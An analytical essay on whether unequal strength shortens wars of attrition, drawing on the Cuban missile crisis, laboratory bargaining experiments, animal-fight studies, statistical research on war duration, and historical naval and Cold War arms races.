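The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, which had very few missiles at home that could reach American territory. Daniel Ellsberg, a junior adviser during the crisis, and his immediate superiors thought that Khrushchev had to back down, and put the chance of war between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. On this view, the Soviet Union lost because it was weaker, and resolve had little to do with it.

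Ellsberg later decided that the much higher estimates of more senior officials had been right. He had not known how far the leaders were losing control of events. Superiority may have made Khrushchev less willing to start a war, but it could not stop a frightened submarine crew from doing so. It also did not make war tolerable for the United States. Kennedy took seriously a CIA assessment that some of the missiles in Cuba were already operational, which meant that an air strike might lead to the destruction of American cities.

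Kennedy's choice of a blockade fits Powell's trade-off between power and risk. The military chiefs wanted a massive air strike and had the forces for it, but Kennedy held most of that power back.

The terms were also less one-sided than the objection implies. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly offered to remove American missiles from Turkey, though these were obsolete and the United States already wanted to replace them. The offer about Turkey probably did not change Khrushchev's decision, since he seems to have made it before Kennedy's letter reached him.

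Superiority and resolve are not really rival explanations, because critical risk depends partly on how much a side would lose in a disaster. If the Soviet Union would have lost 90 in a war and the United States 40, with equal stakes of 10, American superiority would have given the United States twice the Soviet Union's resolve. Ellsberg was wrong to think that such an advantage made the crisis safe and meant it would end automatically.

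Conventional strength may have mattered more than the number of warheads. *Standoffs*, a book chapter on nuclear weapons in crisis bargaining, argues that they are poor tools for coercion, and that a target is more likely to concede when it faces certain defeat or could win only with unbearable losses. The United States could have invaded Cuba, and by 27 October Kennedy's advisers expected it to. Soviet tactical nuclear weapons on the island would have made the invasion far deadlier, but the Soviet Union had little hope of holding Cuba by conventional means.

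Soviet leaders in 1962 faced nuclear inferiority, local military weakness and a rising risk of accident together, so it is impossible to tell from this crisis alone which of them moved Khrushchev. A comparison would need a similar crisis with a different military balance. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) lists selection effects and the search for such counterfactuals among the main difficulties in this field.

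## Experiments with unequal rivals

In a laboratory, an experimenter can set how much each rival loses by waiting and repeat the contest many times, whereas nobody can rerun the Cuban missile crisis with a different balance of power.

### When everyone knows the costs

Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman (2001), in *Volunteering a Public Service*, tested a war of attrition in which all the players knew each other's costs. Three players each waited for someone to take on a task that would benefit the whole group. The volunteer bore a private cost, so volunteering amounted to conceding. The players' payoffs differed, and in theory one particular player should volunteer at once. That outcome is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only equilibrium in which nobody relies on a threat they would not carry out.

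In *War of Attrition*, Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010) found that the player predicted to volunteer did so only 41 per cent of the time. Choosing among the three players at random would have picked that player 33 per cent of the time. The groups also waited much longer than predicted, but this is weaker evidence against the theory because the predicted wait is zero, so mistakes can only lengthen the contest.

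Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the players could not predict what the others would do and so tried to get the best expected payoff under that uncertainty. This explanation generally fits their data well. If it is right, a visible gap in holding power may not be enough to end a contest at once, because each player must also trust the others to draw the same conclusion from the gap. Such trust may be easier with two rivals than with three, where each can hope that either of the others will step in.

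### When each side knows only its own costs

Oprea and colleagues tested the case in which each side has to guess the other's costs. They recruited 190 people at two American universities to play firms in a market with room for only one. In each of 20 rounds, a computer paired them at random. Each player earned 100 points a second while both stayed in the market and 400 once the rival left. Each also paid a randomly drawn cost per second, which the rival could not see. A player with a cost of 250 therefore lost 150 points a second while sharing the market and gained 150 a second alone. The round had a 1 per cent chance of ending each second, so the winner could expect about 100 seconds alone.

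In the last ten rounds, when the players had some experience, the higher-cost player left first in 76 per cent of pairs and the lower-cost player in 18 per cent. In the other 6 per cent, the round ended before anyone left. When the two costs were far apart, the higher-cost player left first almost every time. Oprea and colleagues count 3,800 wars of attrition in all, but 190 people playing 20 rounds in pairs makes 1,900, so they seem to have counted each contest once for each player.

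In equilibrium, all players follow the same rule, and those with higher costs leave sooner. The table applies the rule to three pairs. Holding power is what a player could expect to earn alone, divided by the loss per second of sharing.

| Weaker player's cost | Stronger player's cost | Weaker player's holding power | Stronger player's holding power | Predicted length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 250 | 100 seconds | 100 seconds | 30 seconds |
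| 300 | 220 | 50 seconds | 150 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 300 | 150 | 50 seconds | 500 seconds | 9 seconds |

The first two pairs have the same combined holding power, but the unequal pair finishes much sooner. In the third row, the stronger player is even stronger, but the predicted length stays the same.

The players followed the rule closely, with a median deviation of zero from the predicted exit time, and the match was closest at high costs. Oprea and colleagues plot exit times against the weaker player's cost rather than the gap between the players, but the effect of the gap can be inferred. For a given combined holding power, a wider gap leaves the weaker side with less, so it exits sooner. The experiment therefore supports the prediction that a wider gap shortens the contest. The stronger side also usually wins, unlike in the random equilibrium of the classic model.

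The true difference between equal and unequal pairs is probably smaller than in the table. When two players are equally strong, either may leave early by mistake, and the first to do so ends the contest. There is also little evidence about long contests between strong players, because the analysis covers only rounds that lasted long enough for the predicted exit to happen. A round has a 91 per cent chance of lasting at least 9 seconds, but only a 42 per cent chance of lasting 87 seconds, which is when the predicted exit comes if both players have a cost of 200. Because the rounds ended at random, this does not bias the exit times for a given cost.

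### A wider range of costs

The table uses the narrower of two cost ranges in the experiment. In half of the 16 sessions, costs ran from 95 to 405, and in the other half from 40 to 460. Contests were shorter with the wider range, as predicted.

There are two possible reasons. First, a player with a cost below 100 makes money even while sharing the market, so it never has a reason to leave. These obstinate types make up 14 per cent of players in the wider range but less than 2 per cent in the narrower one. Waiting for a rival to leave is therefore less promising in the wider range, where a player with a cost of 200 should leave after 63 seconds instead of 87. Second, the wider range has more players with costs above 400, who should leave at once because they would lose money even with the market to themselves. More than a quarter of pairs in the wider range include at least one such player,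 compared with 3 per cent in the narrower range. The comparison does not show how much each reason contributed.

Oprea and colleagues also varied how they described the costs. In some sessions players paid to stay in the market, and in others they stayed for free but earned the same amount if they left. Who left and when did not clearly differ between the two versions. Better terms for conceding therefore had about the same effect as a higher cost of waiting, which supports treating them as a loss of holding power.

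### Fights that ended too soon

In *Less fighting than expected*, Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008) also gave their players private costs, but the players gave up too early. Of the 282 people in their sessions at the University of Mannheim, 238 played wars of attrition. The prize was 100 points, worth 50 euro cents. In the most common version, waiting cost each player between 2.2 and 4.4 points a second. A player with a cost of 3.3 would spend the value of the prize in 30 seconds and, in equilibrium, should quit after 18 seconds.

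Players with higher costs did leave sooner. But in this version, where they watched the time and their losses mount on a screen, they held out about 18 per cent less time than predicted, and the two sides together spent about 21 per cent less. The players showed no sign of moving closer to equilibrium over the rounds.

In another version, the players set their limits in advance and the computer worked out who had won. These limits were about 8 per cent shorter than predicted, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The two versions are strategically the same, and Hörisch and Kirchkamp do not know why a running clock would make people give up sooner. The estimates are uncertain enough that the clock may have made no difference.

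Risk aversion could explain some of the early exits, because it makes every player in their model quit sooner. The result still surprised them, because people spend more than theory predicts in most of the related experiments they review. In those experiments, each side usually chooses its spending in advance and pays all of it, whereas the winner of a war of attrition pays only until the loser leaves.

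Players also responded less to their own costs than theory predicts. This matters more for the prediction about unequal rivals than their general tendency to leave early. If everyone left 18 per cent early, unequal pairs would still finish sooner than equal pairs by the same proportion. But if weak and strong players behave more alike than predicted, a given gap in holding power shortens the contest by less.

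Hörisch and Kirchkamp saw hints that this response weakened further as the range of costs grew. Such weakening might cancel or reverse the shortening that Oprea and colleagues found, but the trend was not statistically significant. The trend is also weak evidence about inequality, because in three of the four ranges the highest cost was twice the lowest, so costs rose across those three without becoming more unequal in relative terms.

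In most sessions, players faced the same partner for six rounds in a row. In three others, partners changed every round, and players behaved much the same. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people resist now to avoid later demands. Each player drew a new cost every round, so giving up in one round revealed little about that player's holding power in the next. A fairer test would keep the costs fixed and let one side make repeated demands.

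### Imitating an obstinate bargainer

In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested Abreu and Gul's bargaining model in the laboratory. They introduced obstinate types and observed whether other players copied them.

Some players imitated obstinate bargainers, while others opened with a demand low enough to give an obstinate bargainer what he would ask for. But players made aggressive demands more often, and stayed in conflict longer before agreeing, than the theory predicts.

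These two departures may be linked. In the earlier example of Abreu and Gul's model, two equally patient sides each demanded 60 per cent of the pie and took 2.5 years on average to settle. If both demand 70 per cent, each side's concession rate falls from 20 to 7.5 per cent a year, and the average delay rises to more than six and a half years. People who ask for too much should therefore take longer to settle, even if they follow the theory after that.

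The experiment supports the idea that flexible people pretend to be obstinate, which is part of the theory's explanation for delay. It does not establish that a gap in patience shortens the delay. In the model, that happens only if the less patient side recognises its weakness and expects its rival to recognise it too. The players in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiment had trouble with this kind of reasoning.

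### Starting a fight and prolonging one

Other experiments test whether unequal power prevents conflict, including Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields's *When parity promotes peace* (2014) and work by Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2017). Because these experiments are about whether conflicts start, neither answer would settle how long conflicts last.

Suppose 40 of 100 equal pairs fight, for 10 minutes on average, and the rest settle at once. The average over all 100 pairs is 4 minutes. Suppose also that only 20 of 100 unequal pairs fight, but for 25 minutes on average because the easy cases settle at once. Inequality has halved the number of fights but raised the average over all pairs to 5 minutes. The reverse is also possible, with inequality causing more fights but making them shorter.

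Many laboratory contests cannot measure how long each rival would hold out, because each side chooses only once how much to spend. Then either the higher spender wins or a lottery weighted by spending picks the winner. These experiments can still show whether unequal rivals fight and how much they waste.

In *Fight or Flight*, van Leeuwen, Offerman and van de Ven studied a game in which two players compete for a prize, each knowing only their own strength. They can fight, flee or wait. If one flees before a battle, the other gets a bonus on top of the prize, which gives a strong player a reason to wait for the rival to leave. When the bonus is of intermediate size, theory predicts that weaker players will flee before others start to fight, so waiting reduces the number of battles.

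In this game, a standoff can end quickly because a weak player fled or because a strong player attacked, so its length doesn't show whether the players avoided a battle or started one. The experiment supported the main predictions, but some players fought when another choice would have paid them more.

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models on scenarios that include 379 games of Chicken. All the games are symmetric, and each side chooses only once. The researchers left out differences in power to isolate the basic dilemma, so their results do not show whether inequality shortens a contest.

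### Small stakes and assigned strength

The stakes in these experiments were small. In Oprea and colleagues' experiment, winning was worth about $5 to a player with a cost of 250, and only if a random draw at the end picked that round for payment. The results do not show whether a government facing defeat or a firm facing bankruptcy would hold out much longer than someone risking a few dollars, or panic and leave sooner.

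The contests were also too short for patience to matter. Oprea and colleagues used the 1 per cent chance of ending to imitate impatience, but it was the same for both players. Players rarely ran out of money either. In the sessions where players paid to stay, they started each round with 25,000 points, and only three ever used them up. Hörisch and Kirchkamp gave each player 2,500 points to compete for prizes of 100. Almost all the inequality in these two experiments therefore came from differences in the cost of waiting or the reward for leaving. The experiments did little to test gaps in patience and financial reserves, two of the other components of holding power.

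The experimenters also told both players the exact range from which both their costs were drawn. Neither player therefore looked stronger beforehand, though one might turn out to be. Testing Myatt's theory of perceived strength would require giving the two players visibly different ranges.

Assigned payoffs may also make people less willing to use an advantage. In many experiments, bargainers exploit a strong position less than theory predicts. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, therefore had players earn their fallback payoffs instead of assigning them. If people hesitate to press an advantage they got by luck, experiments with random costs could understate the effects of inequality. Assigned costs also leave out real rivals' efforts to build reserves, recruit allies and conceal weaknesses before a contest.

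None of the waiting games with private costs involved a shared disaster. In Oprea and colleagues' experiment, the random end of a round stopped players from earning more but did not take away what they already had. A closer test of brinkmanship would give both players something valuable at the start, and each extra second of waiting would raise the chance that they both lose it.

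## How long unequal animals and states fight

Biologists have compared how long animal fights last with the strength of the two sides, and political scientists have done the same for wars. The biologists' method is useful for wars too, because it separates two reasons why an unequal fight might be short.

### Comparing strengths or reaching a limit

Biologists call an animal's fighting ability its resource holding potential. It depends on body size, energy reserves and weapons such as claws or horns. It resembles holding power but leaves out how much the animal wants the prize.

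The weaker animal might decide to leave in either of two ways. In mutual assessment, it compares its strength with its rival's and leaves when it judges itself the weaker. In Enquist and Leimar's 1983 sequential assessment model, which is of this kind, the rivals learn about each other by something like statistical sampling, so they detect a large difference after a few exchanges and a small one only after many. In self-assessment, an animal ignores its rival's strength and fights until it reaches its own limit of time, energy or injury. The weaker animal usually reaches its limit first.

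Suppose strength runs from 0 to 10. Under self-assessment, a fight lasts one minute for each point of the loser's strength. Under mutual assessment, it lasts 10 minutes minus one minute for each point of difference between the rivals' strengths.

| Loser's strength | Winner's strength | Length under self-assessment | Length under mutual assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 minutes | 8 minutes |
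| 2 | 8 | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 6 | 8 | 6 minutes | 8 minutes |

A stronger loser lengthens the fight in both cases. A stronger winner shortens it only if the animals compare themselves.

Researchers used to look mainly at the difference in strength between the two animals. According to *The Association Between Play Fighting and Information Gathering during Subsequent Contests*, they took shorter fights at larger differences as "diagnostic" of mutual assessment. But Taylor and Elwood showed in *The mismeasure of animal contests* (2003) that self-assessment, in which neither animal sizes up the other, produces the same pattern. Suppose strength runs from 0 to 10 points and an animal can fight for one minute per point. If two animals differ by 8 points, the weaker one has at most 2 and can't last more than two minutes, while two equal animals might both have 9. If all strengths are equally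 common, fights average five minutes between equals, four minutes when the gap is 2 points and one minute when it is 8.

Taylor and Elwood's remedy was to relate a fight's duration separately to the loser's strength and the winner's strength. Under mutual assessment, fights should be longer when losers are stronger and shorter when winners are stronger. Under self-assessment, duration should rise steeply with the loser's strength and only slightly with the winner's. The slight rise occurs because weak winners can beat only weak losers, who give up sooner.

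A stronger animal injures its rival faster and drives it to its limit sooner, which can shorten the fight even if each animal assesses only its own strength. Shorter fights with stronger winners therefore don't prove that animals compare their strength with their rivals', but if fights last longer when the winner is stronger, that is evidence against it.

Both kinds of assessment fit the prediction that, for a given combined strength, unequal rivals finish sooner. They lead to different predictions about what happens when the stronger side gets stronger and the weaker side stays the same.

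### What animals do

Massote, Palaoro and colleagues (2025), in *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?*, combined studies of 36 species. For each study, they calculated how closely fight length followed the loser's strength and the winner's. They expected animals that fight with weapons to compare their strength with their opponent's, because an animal that always fights to its limit would soon suffer serious injuries.

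They found the opposite. In the 22 species that use weapons in physical fights, contests lasted longer on average when the loser was stronger, but their length had no consistent link to the winner's strength. Self-assessment predicts this pattern. Of the 14 species with less dangerous contests, five seemed to use self-assessment, five seemed to use mutual assessment and four fitted neither.

Massote and colleagues suggest that animals fight to their limits when losing would take away most of their chance to reproduce. In some fig wasp species, males fight over females inside a fig. Losers rarely breed, and males often kill their rivals. A male damselfly that loses a territory can look for another or try a different way to mate, so he has more reason to leave a fight he is likely to lose. This explanation fits the idea that stakes are part of holding power, but the researchers couldn't test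 it because they had no measure of lifetime reproductive success.

The averages also hide differences between studies that are far larger than chance would explain. Animals may change their method of assessment during a fight. Some species compare strengths while they display at a distance, then rely on self-assessment once they make contact. *Modelling animal contests based on spatio-temporal dynamics* argues that models based on only one method apply to few real contests, and proposes one that allows any mixture of the two.

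In *The influence of experience on contest assessment strategies*, Camerlink, Turner and colleagues (2017) staged two contests for each of 316 pigs. Many contests produced a clear winner without a fight, most often in the second contest and between pigs of unequal fighting ability. In the first contest, when the pigs had no experience, contests took a greater toll when the loser was a better fighter. Unequal strength may therefore prevent some fights, while the loser's endurance may determine how long the others last. A researcher who recorded only the fights would miss the first effect.

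### Briffa's test on wars

Briffa (2014), in *What Determines the Duration of War?*, applied the biologists' test to states. He analyzed 44 wars between 1823 and 2003 from the Correlates of War project, a public dataset on international conflict. Each war had one state on each side and a clear winner.

He measured each state's power in the year it entered the war by its number of soldiers, total population, urban population, energy consumption and score on a composite index. The index gives the state's share of the world total across several such measures, including military spending and iron and steel production.

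He first checked whether each of the five measures helped to predict who won, and all did. He then used separate statistical models to relate a war's length to the winner's power, the loser's power and the relative difference between them. The table gives the direction of each result and its P-value, the probability of seeing a pattern at least that strong if power had nothing to do with duration. Researchers usually treat P-values above 0.05 as inconclusive.

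| Measure of power | Stronger winner | Stronger loser | Wider gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite index | longer (0.015) | longer (0.02) | shorter (0.08) |
| Soldiers | longer (0.005) | longer (0.03) | no clear effect (0.15) |
| Total population | longer (0.01) | longer (0.06) | shorter (0.06) |
| Urban population | no clear effect (0.2) | longer (0.08) | shorter (0.06) |
| Energy consumption | no clear effect (0.8) | no clear effect (0.3) | longer (0.04) |

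Briffa gives no slopes, so his results show the direction of the effects but not their size.

Wars lasted longer when winners were stronger, the reverse of what mutual assessment predicts. Briffa concludes that losing states do not decide to give up by comparing their fighting power with the enemy's. He thinks wars are closer to attrition, in which each side fights to its own limit.

But the fit with self-assessment isn't close either, because the link with the winner's power was at least as strong as the link with the loser's. In most animal contests, the loser ends the fight by leaving. Briffa suggests that a winning state may keep fighting after it has done enough to win, either to discourage the loser from starting another war or to get better terms. If he is right, the length of a war is a poor measure of how long the loser held out, because the war may continue after the loser offers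 to surrender.

The energy result is the opposite of what was predicted. Briffa gives it little weight and calls energy the weakest predictor of victory, but by his test statistics energy was the second strongest of the five predictors.

His conclusion about comparison also depends on separate models that do not hold the other side's power constant. Large states may fight longer wars for reasons unrelated to the gap in power, such as deeper reserves. Suppose a war lasts half a month for each unit of the two sides' combined power, minus a quarter of a month for each unit of difference between them. Two states with 10 units each fight for 10 months. If one of them grows to 20 units, the war lasts 12.5 months, because the extra power adds 5 months and the gap subtracts only 2.5. But if the original 20 units are split 15 to 5, the war lasts 7.5 months.

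In this example, wars last longer when the winner is more powerful, as Briffa found, but among pairs with the same combined power, more unequal pairs still fight shorter wars. His results are therefore compatible with the prediction, though they count against the simpler idea that a state can shorten a war just by becoming stronger.

### Wars between well-matched armies

Several studies have found that wars between well-matched sides last longer. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* lists five such studies, along with a 2004 study by Bueno de Mesquita, Koch and Siverson that did not find this.

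Bennett and Stam's *The Duration of Interstate Wars, 1816–1985* (1996) modelled the chance that a war would end at each point, given that it had lasted until then. Strategy, terrain and military capabilities were among the main explanations for how long wars lasted, and such factors mattered more than the type of government.

Slantchev (2004), in *How Initiators End Their Wars*, used 104 interstate wars from 1816 to 1991. In slides from the previous year, *How Initiators End Their Wars?* (2003), he gives a formula for how evenly matched two armies are:

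parity = 1 − |*M*<sub>1</sub> − *M*<sub>2</sub>| / (*M*<sub>1</sub> + *M*<sub>2</sub>),

where *M*<sub>1</sub> and *M*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of soldiers on each side. Equal armies score 1, and the score approaches 0 as one side becomes overwhelmingly larger.

In the slides, the coefficient on military parity is 1.17, with a standard error of 0.54. The model multiplies expected duration by *e* raised to the coefficient times the change in parity, so moving from 0 to 1 makes a war 3.2 times as long. The table applies this to less extreme cases.

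| Ratio of soldiers | Parity | Length compared with a war between equal armies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 to 1 | 0.67 | 68% |
| 3 to 1 | 0.5 | 56% |
| 9 to 1 | 0.2 | 39% |

For a ratio of 3 to 1, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a war's length is wide, from 33 to 95 per cent of the length of a war between equals.

Slantchev's model also controls for the total number of soldiers on both sides, so the comparison is between wars with the same combined forces divided differently. This is close to the comparison the prediction calls for. The total itself had no clear effect.

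Slantchev's result contradicts Briffa's. If one army grows from 100,000 to 300,000 while its rival stays at 100,000, Slantchev's estimates imply a war about 44 per cent shorter. Briffa found that wars with larger winning armies lasted longer. Slantchev's result probably deserves more weight on this question, because he considers both armies together and allows for terrain, shared borders and the number of states involved.

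The result was different for reserves, which Slantchev measures by population. The coefficient on parity in reserves was −0.68, which would mean shorter wars between equally populous sides, but the standard error of 0.53 is too large to be sure of the direction. An army in the field helps a state win battles, but reserves may matter more for how long it can hold out. Slantchev's evidence for the prediction therefore comes from armies in the field, which may be the weaker measure of holding power.

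Slantchev interprets parity between armies as greater uncertainty about who would win, which keeps them fighting until the results persuade one side to accept worse terms. Other results in the 2004 article fit this view. Initiators tended to do worse in longer wars, and stronger initiators were slower to revise their expectations. Greater strength could therefore prolong a war, because a strong state that starts one may need many defeats to accept that it is losing.

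*Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* gives a similar reason for long wars between equals. Closely matched armies trade victories and defeats, so each battle is weak evidence of who will win the war. The paper's model assumes that evenly matched wars last longer. If the defender wins a conventional war with probability *p*, the war ends at a rate proportional to 1/[*p*(1 − *p*)]. If a war at even odds lasts 10 months on average, one at odds of 9 to 1 lasts an average of 3.6 months.

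When a weak defender adds troops, the war becomes more even and therefore longer. Once the odds reach 50 to 50, adding more troops shortens it.

None of these models predicts individual wars well. The median war in Slantchev's data lasted 5.6 months, and his model's median error was 3.8 months. His slides give Bennett and Stam's model, which used more variables, a median error of 5.1 months. *Revisiting predictions of war duration* later corrected the accuracy that Bennett and Stam had reported, so this comparison may be unfair. After the correction, their model still predicted better than a naive one.

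The studies also disagree about whether wars become more or less likely to end as they go on. Bennett and Stam found no change in the chance of ending once they controlled for other variables, which is what random concession in the classic war of attrition would produce. Slantchev's estimates imply that the chance rises during the first few months and then falls. This pattern is closer to Gieczewski's model, in which conditions usually take time to reach a surrender point. But the later fall could also occur because wars that are easier to end finish first, leaving the more difficult ones.

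### Crises with one nuclear power

In *Winning with the Bomb*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) studied international crises from 1945 to 2000, most of which ended without a full-scale war. They argue that a state wins more often and has shorter crises when its opponent expects more harm from the crisis. Nuclear weapons make the worst outcome more harmful but also less likely, so it is not obvious in advance whether they raise the expected harm.

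The record suggests that crises between unequal states are shorter. When only one side had nuclear weapons, that side was more likely to win, and the expected length of the crisis was substantially shorter than between two non-nuclear states. A nuclear state was less likely to win against another nuclear state than against a non-nuclear one.

This is weaker evidence that unequal power shortens brinkmanship than it first appears. A pair with one nuclear state has a wider gap in power than a pair with none, but it also has more combined power. The shorter crises could therefore be due to the greater damage a war could do rather than to the inequality. Comparing crises between two nuclear states with both of the other groups would help to separate these explanations. If the potential damage alone explained the difference, crises between two nuclear states should also be short.

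Nuclear states also tend to have large conventional forces, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, and these might explain part of the result.

### Counting power

A state's measured power depends on what a researcher counts. In Briffa's example of animals that fight in groups, a larger group's advantage grows in proportion to its numbers if it keeps its extra members in reserve, but with the square of its numbers if they all join in at once and each enemy faces several attackers. In the second case, a group twice as large as its rival has four times the fighting power. Two armies could therefore be moderately or very unequal, depending on whether the larger one can bring all its soldiers to the front.

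A good predictor of who wins may be a poor predictor of how long the fight lasts. Large bodies and large weapons both help sea anemones win, but only weapon size affects how long they fight. In the wars Briffa studied, urban population was the best predictor of victory, but its link to the length of the war was doubtful at best.

Distance reduces the power a state can use. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) argues that researchers have generally overlooked this when debating whether equal or unequal power leads to military disputes. If a state has three times as many soldiers as its rival but can support only half of them overseas, the ratio at the front is 1.5 to 1. On Slantchev's scale, parity rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and his estimates imply a war about 40 per cent longer.

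In *Military Coalitions and Crisis Duration*, Chiba and Johnson (2019) argue that a coalition adds to a state's power and improves its chances, but prolongs a crisis by complicating the bargaining. They acknowledge that states may also be more likely to seek partners in disputes that were already hard to settle. If so, simply comparing crises with and without coalitions would exaggerate the delay that coalitions cause.

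Researchers must also choose whether to measure inequality as a difference or a ratio. Armies of 1.2 million and 1 million differ by 200,000 soldiers, while armies of 100,000 and 50,000 differ by only 50,000. The first pair is more unequal by difference, but the second is more unequal by ratio. If large states tend to fight longer wars, researchers who use differences may find that inequality prolongs war, while those who use ratios may find the reverse in the same data. Briffa and Slantchev both use relative measures, so this choice does not explain why they disagree.

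Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari (2020) distinguish military power, what a side can take by force, from political power, what it gets without fighting. In their theory, a war is more likely to be long when political power is initially more unequal than military power. Suppose a ruling group controls 90 per cent of a country's revenue but would win a civil war only 60 per cent of the time. The opposition then has a lot to gain from fighting and a fair chance of winning.

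### Which fights enter the data

Lists of wars are subject to the selection effect described earlier, because they leave out disputes that the weaker state concedes without fighting. Records of crises miss fewer of these, but they still leave out demands that the weaker side accepts before a crisis develops. Slantchev's data may therefore understate how much inequality shortens contests. They could instead overstate it if the weak states that do fight are mostly those that overrated themselves and soon collapse.

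Briffa's sample is narrower than Slantchev's. He left out coalitions, stalemates and wars that turned into other wars, to make his data comparable with fights between two animals. Stalemates are likely when neither side can overpower the other, so leaving them out probably removes some long wars between equals and weakens the link between inequality and short wars. Slantchev included wars that ended in compromise, and only 37 of his 104 wars ended in outright victory or defeat for the state that started them.

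Both samples also mix wars that were short for different reasons. *Explaining War Termination* examines 23 wars between 1945 and 1992 and finds that several combinations of causes produced short wars, and that the same factor could have different effects in different circumstances. Wars that reached a quick ceasefire almost always began with massive fighting, but such fighting did not guarantee a quick ceasefire. An average effect of military parity, such as Slantchev's, may therefore be a poor guide to how long a particular war will last.

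### Strong states with little at stake

Counts of soldiers and factories do not measure how much a state is willing to lose. The smaller side may have far more at stake, as in the colonial wars discussed earlier. Expanding the larger state's army would then widen the measured gap in power without changing how much that state wants to win.

Catherine and Jean-Pierre Langlois tried to measure this willingness by the size of a state's army relative to its population. A country of 10 million people with 500,000 soldiers has 5 per cent of its people under arms, and so bears a much heavier burden than a country of 200 million with a million soldiers, which has only 0.5 per cent. Briffa reports that the Langloises found this burden influenced the other side's decision to give up. His own results concern the ability to fight, so states might still compare their willingness to continue even if they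 do not compare their strength.

How long states fight also depends on what they are fighting over. *Time is on my side?* compares military conflicts over land, maritime areas and rivers. Conflicts that broke out later in a dispute lasted longer, but only when the dispute was over land. Two pairs of states with identical armies could therefore fight for different lengths of time.

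## Arms races and market contests between unequal rivals

States and firms can also wear each other down by spending. In an arms race, each government pays for weapons it may never use, and the race lasts until one side accepts second place, the two agree on limits or a war breaks out. Firms are in a similar contest when they sell below cost to drive each other out of a market. The cost of holding out is hard to measure in most crises, but in these contests it appears in budgets and accounts.

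### Building to show who can build more

Social scientists have explained arms races in three main ways. One theory treats them as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the spiral model, two states that only want to be safe mistake each other's precautions for aggression. In the deterrence model, the states want incompatible things, and each arms so that the other can't take advantage of it. *Arms Races and Arms Control* (Kydd 2000) turns the deterrence model into a formal game. In this game, races arise when two states' interests conflict and it is uncertain whether at least one of them can bear the strain of higher military spending.

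Building arms shows what a government can afford, so it would achieve little if both governments already knew which of them would have to stop first. They could instead settle on terms that reflected this and save the money.

Suppose A can pay for six battleships a year indefinitely. A thinks B is equally likely to be strong (able to sustain eight a year) or weak (able to sustain only three). B builds eight in the first year, but a weak B could also do this for a while by borrowing. If half of weak Bs would bluff in this way, the chance that B is strong rises from 50 to 67 per cent. If B keeps building eight a year, and half of the remaining bluffers would give up each year, the chance reaches 80 per cent after the second year and 89 per cent after the third, which gives A good reason to settle.

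On this account, a race lasts until the rivals learn which of them is stronger. If everyone knew that A could build 12 a year, it would hardly matter which kind of rival B was, so a wide gap should prevent a race or end it quickly if it is visible, but may not if neither side can measure it. Kydd's model also supports a common criticism of arms control, that it is difficult to achieve when most needed.

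### Britain and Germany at sea

In 1906, Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so fast and heavily armed that it made earlier ones obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany had been expanding its fleet since 1898 and now had a chance to catch up. Its economy was about as large as Britain's, but it also had to pay for a large army, and its central government had little power to raise direct taxes. By 1913, Britain was spending roughly twice as much as Germany on its navy. When war began in 1914, Britain had 29 modern battleships and battlecruisers to Germany's 17.

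Britain and Germany could count each other's ships, but neither knew how much tax the other's voters would tolerate. In 1909, after a scare about German shipbuilding, Britain ordered eight of the new ships in one year instead of four, and its government proposed higher taxes on income and land to pay for them and for old-age pensions. This gave Germany much better evidence that Britain would keep outbuilding it. From 1912, Germany gave priority to its army. In February 1913, Admiral Tirpitz, who had planned the German fleet, told a parliamentary committee that he could accept a British lead of 16 to 10 in battleships.

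If that counts as yielding, the race lasted about six years, and the side with less money to spare for ships gave way. Kydd's mechanism fits these events fairly well. But Russia was rebuilding its army after losing a war to Japan in 1905, which gave Germany another reason to turn back to its own. Germany might have slowed its shipbuilding even if Britain had built less. It never signed a naval agreement, and talks in 1912 failed partly because it wanted a promise of British neutrality in return. The war that followed grew out of a crisis in the Balkans, so we can learn little from it about how the naval race would have ended.

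### The Washington treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all had big battleship programmes planned or under way. American economic output was roughly three times Britain's and six times Japan's. Britain owed the United States large war debts, and Japan's navy took up about a third of its national budget in 1921. In February 1922, a little over three years after the armistice, the three countries signed a treaty in Washington that limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan to 315,000, a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3.

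It is hard to say who yielded. Britain accepted equality with another navy after a century of supremacy. Japan had asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage and settled for 60. The United States, which could best afford to keep building, scrapped or cancelled most of the battleships it had under construction.

American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams during the conference, so the American negotiators knew that Japan would accept 60 per cent if pressed. This removed much of the uncertainty that sustains a race in Kydd's model, but only for the Americans and only at the end of the race. Japan also won a promise that the United States and Britain would not build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, so its smaller fleet could still match either of theirs near home.

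The race was short and the rivals were unequal, which fits the prediction. But all three governments were under pressure to cut spending after the war, and the American Congress was reluctant to pay for the ships. Three equal powers in that situation might have stopped just as soon. The treaty also didn't limit total cruiser tonnage, and the three navies kept competing to build cruisers.

### Forty years of unequal racing

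By the usual estimates, the Soviet economy was between a third and a half the size of the American one for most of the Cold War. The arms race between the two countries still lasted about four decades, until the Soviet Union gave up the contest and then collapsed in 1991.

A poorer country can match a richer rival's military spending by devoting a larger share of its output to it. If one economy produces 100 and the other 40, the second must spend 15 per cent of its output to match 6 per cent of the first's. These figures are invented, but the percentages are close to many estimates for the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1980s. The Soviet government could impose this burden for a long time because it did not have to win competitive elections. The gap in holding power was therefore smaller than the gap in output.

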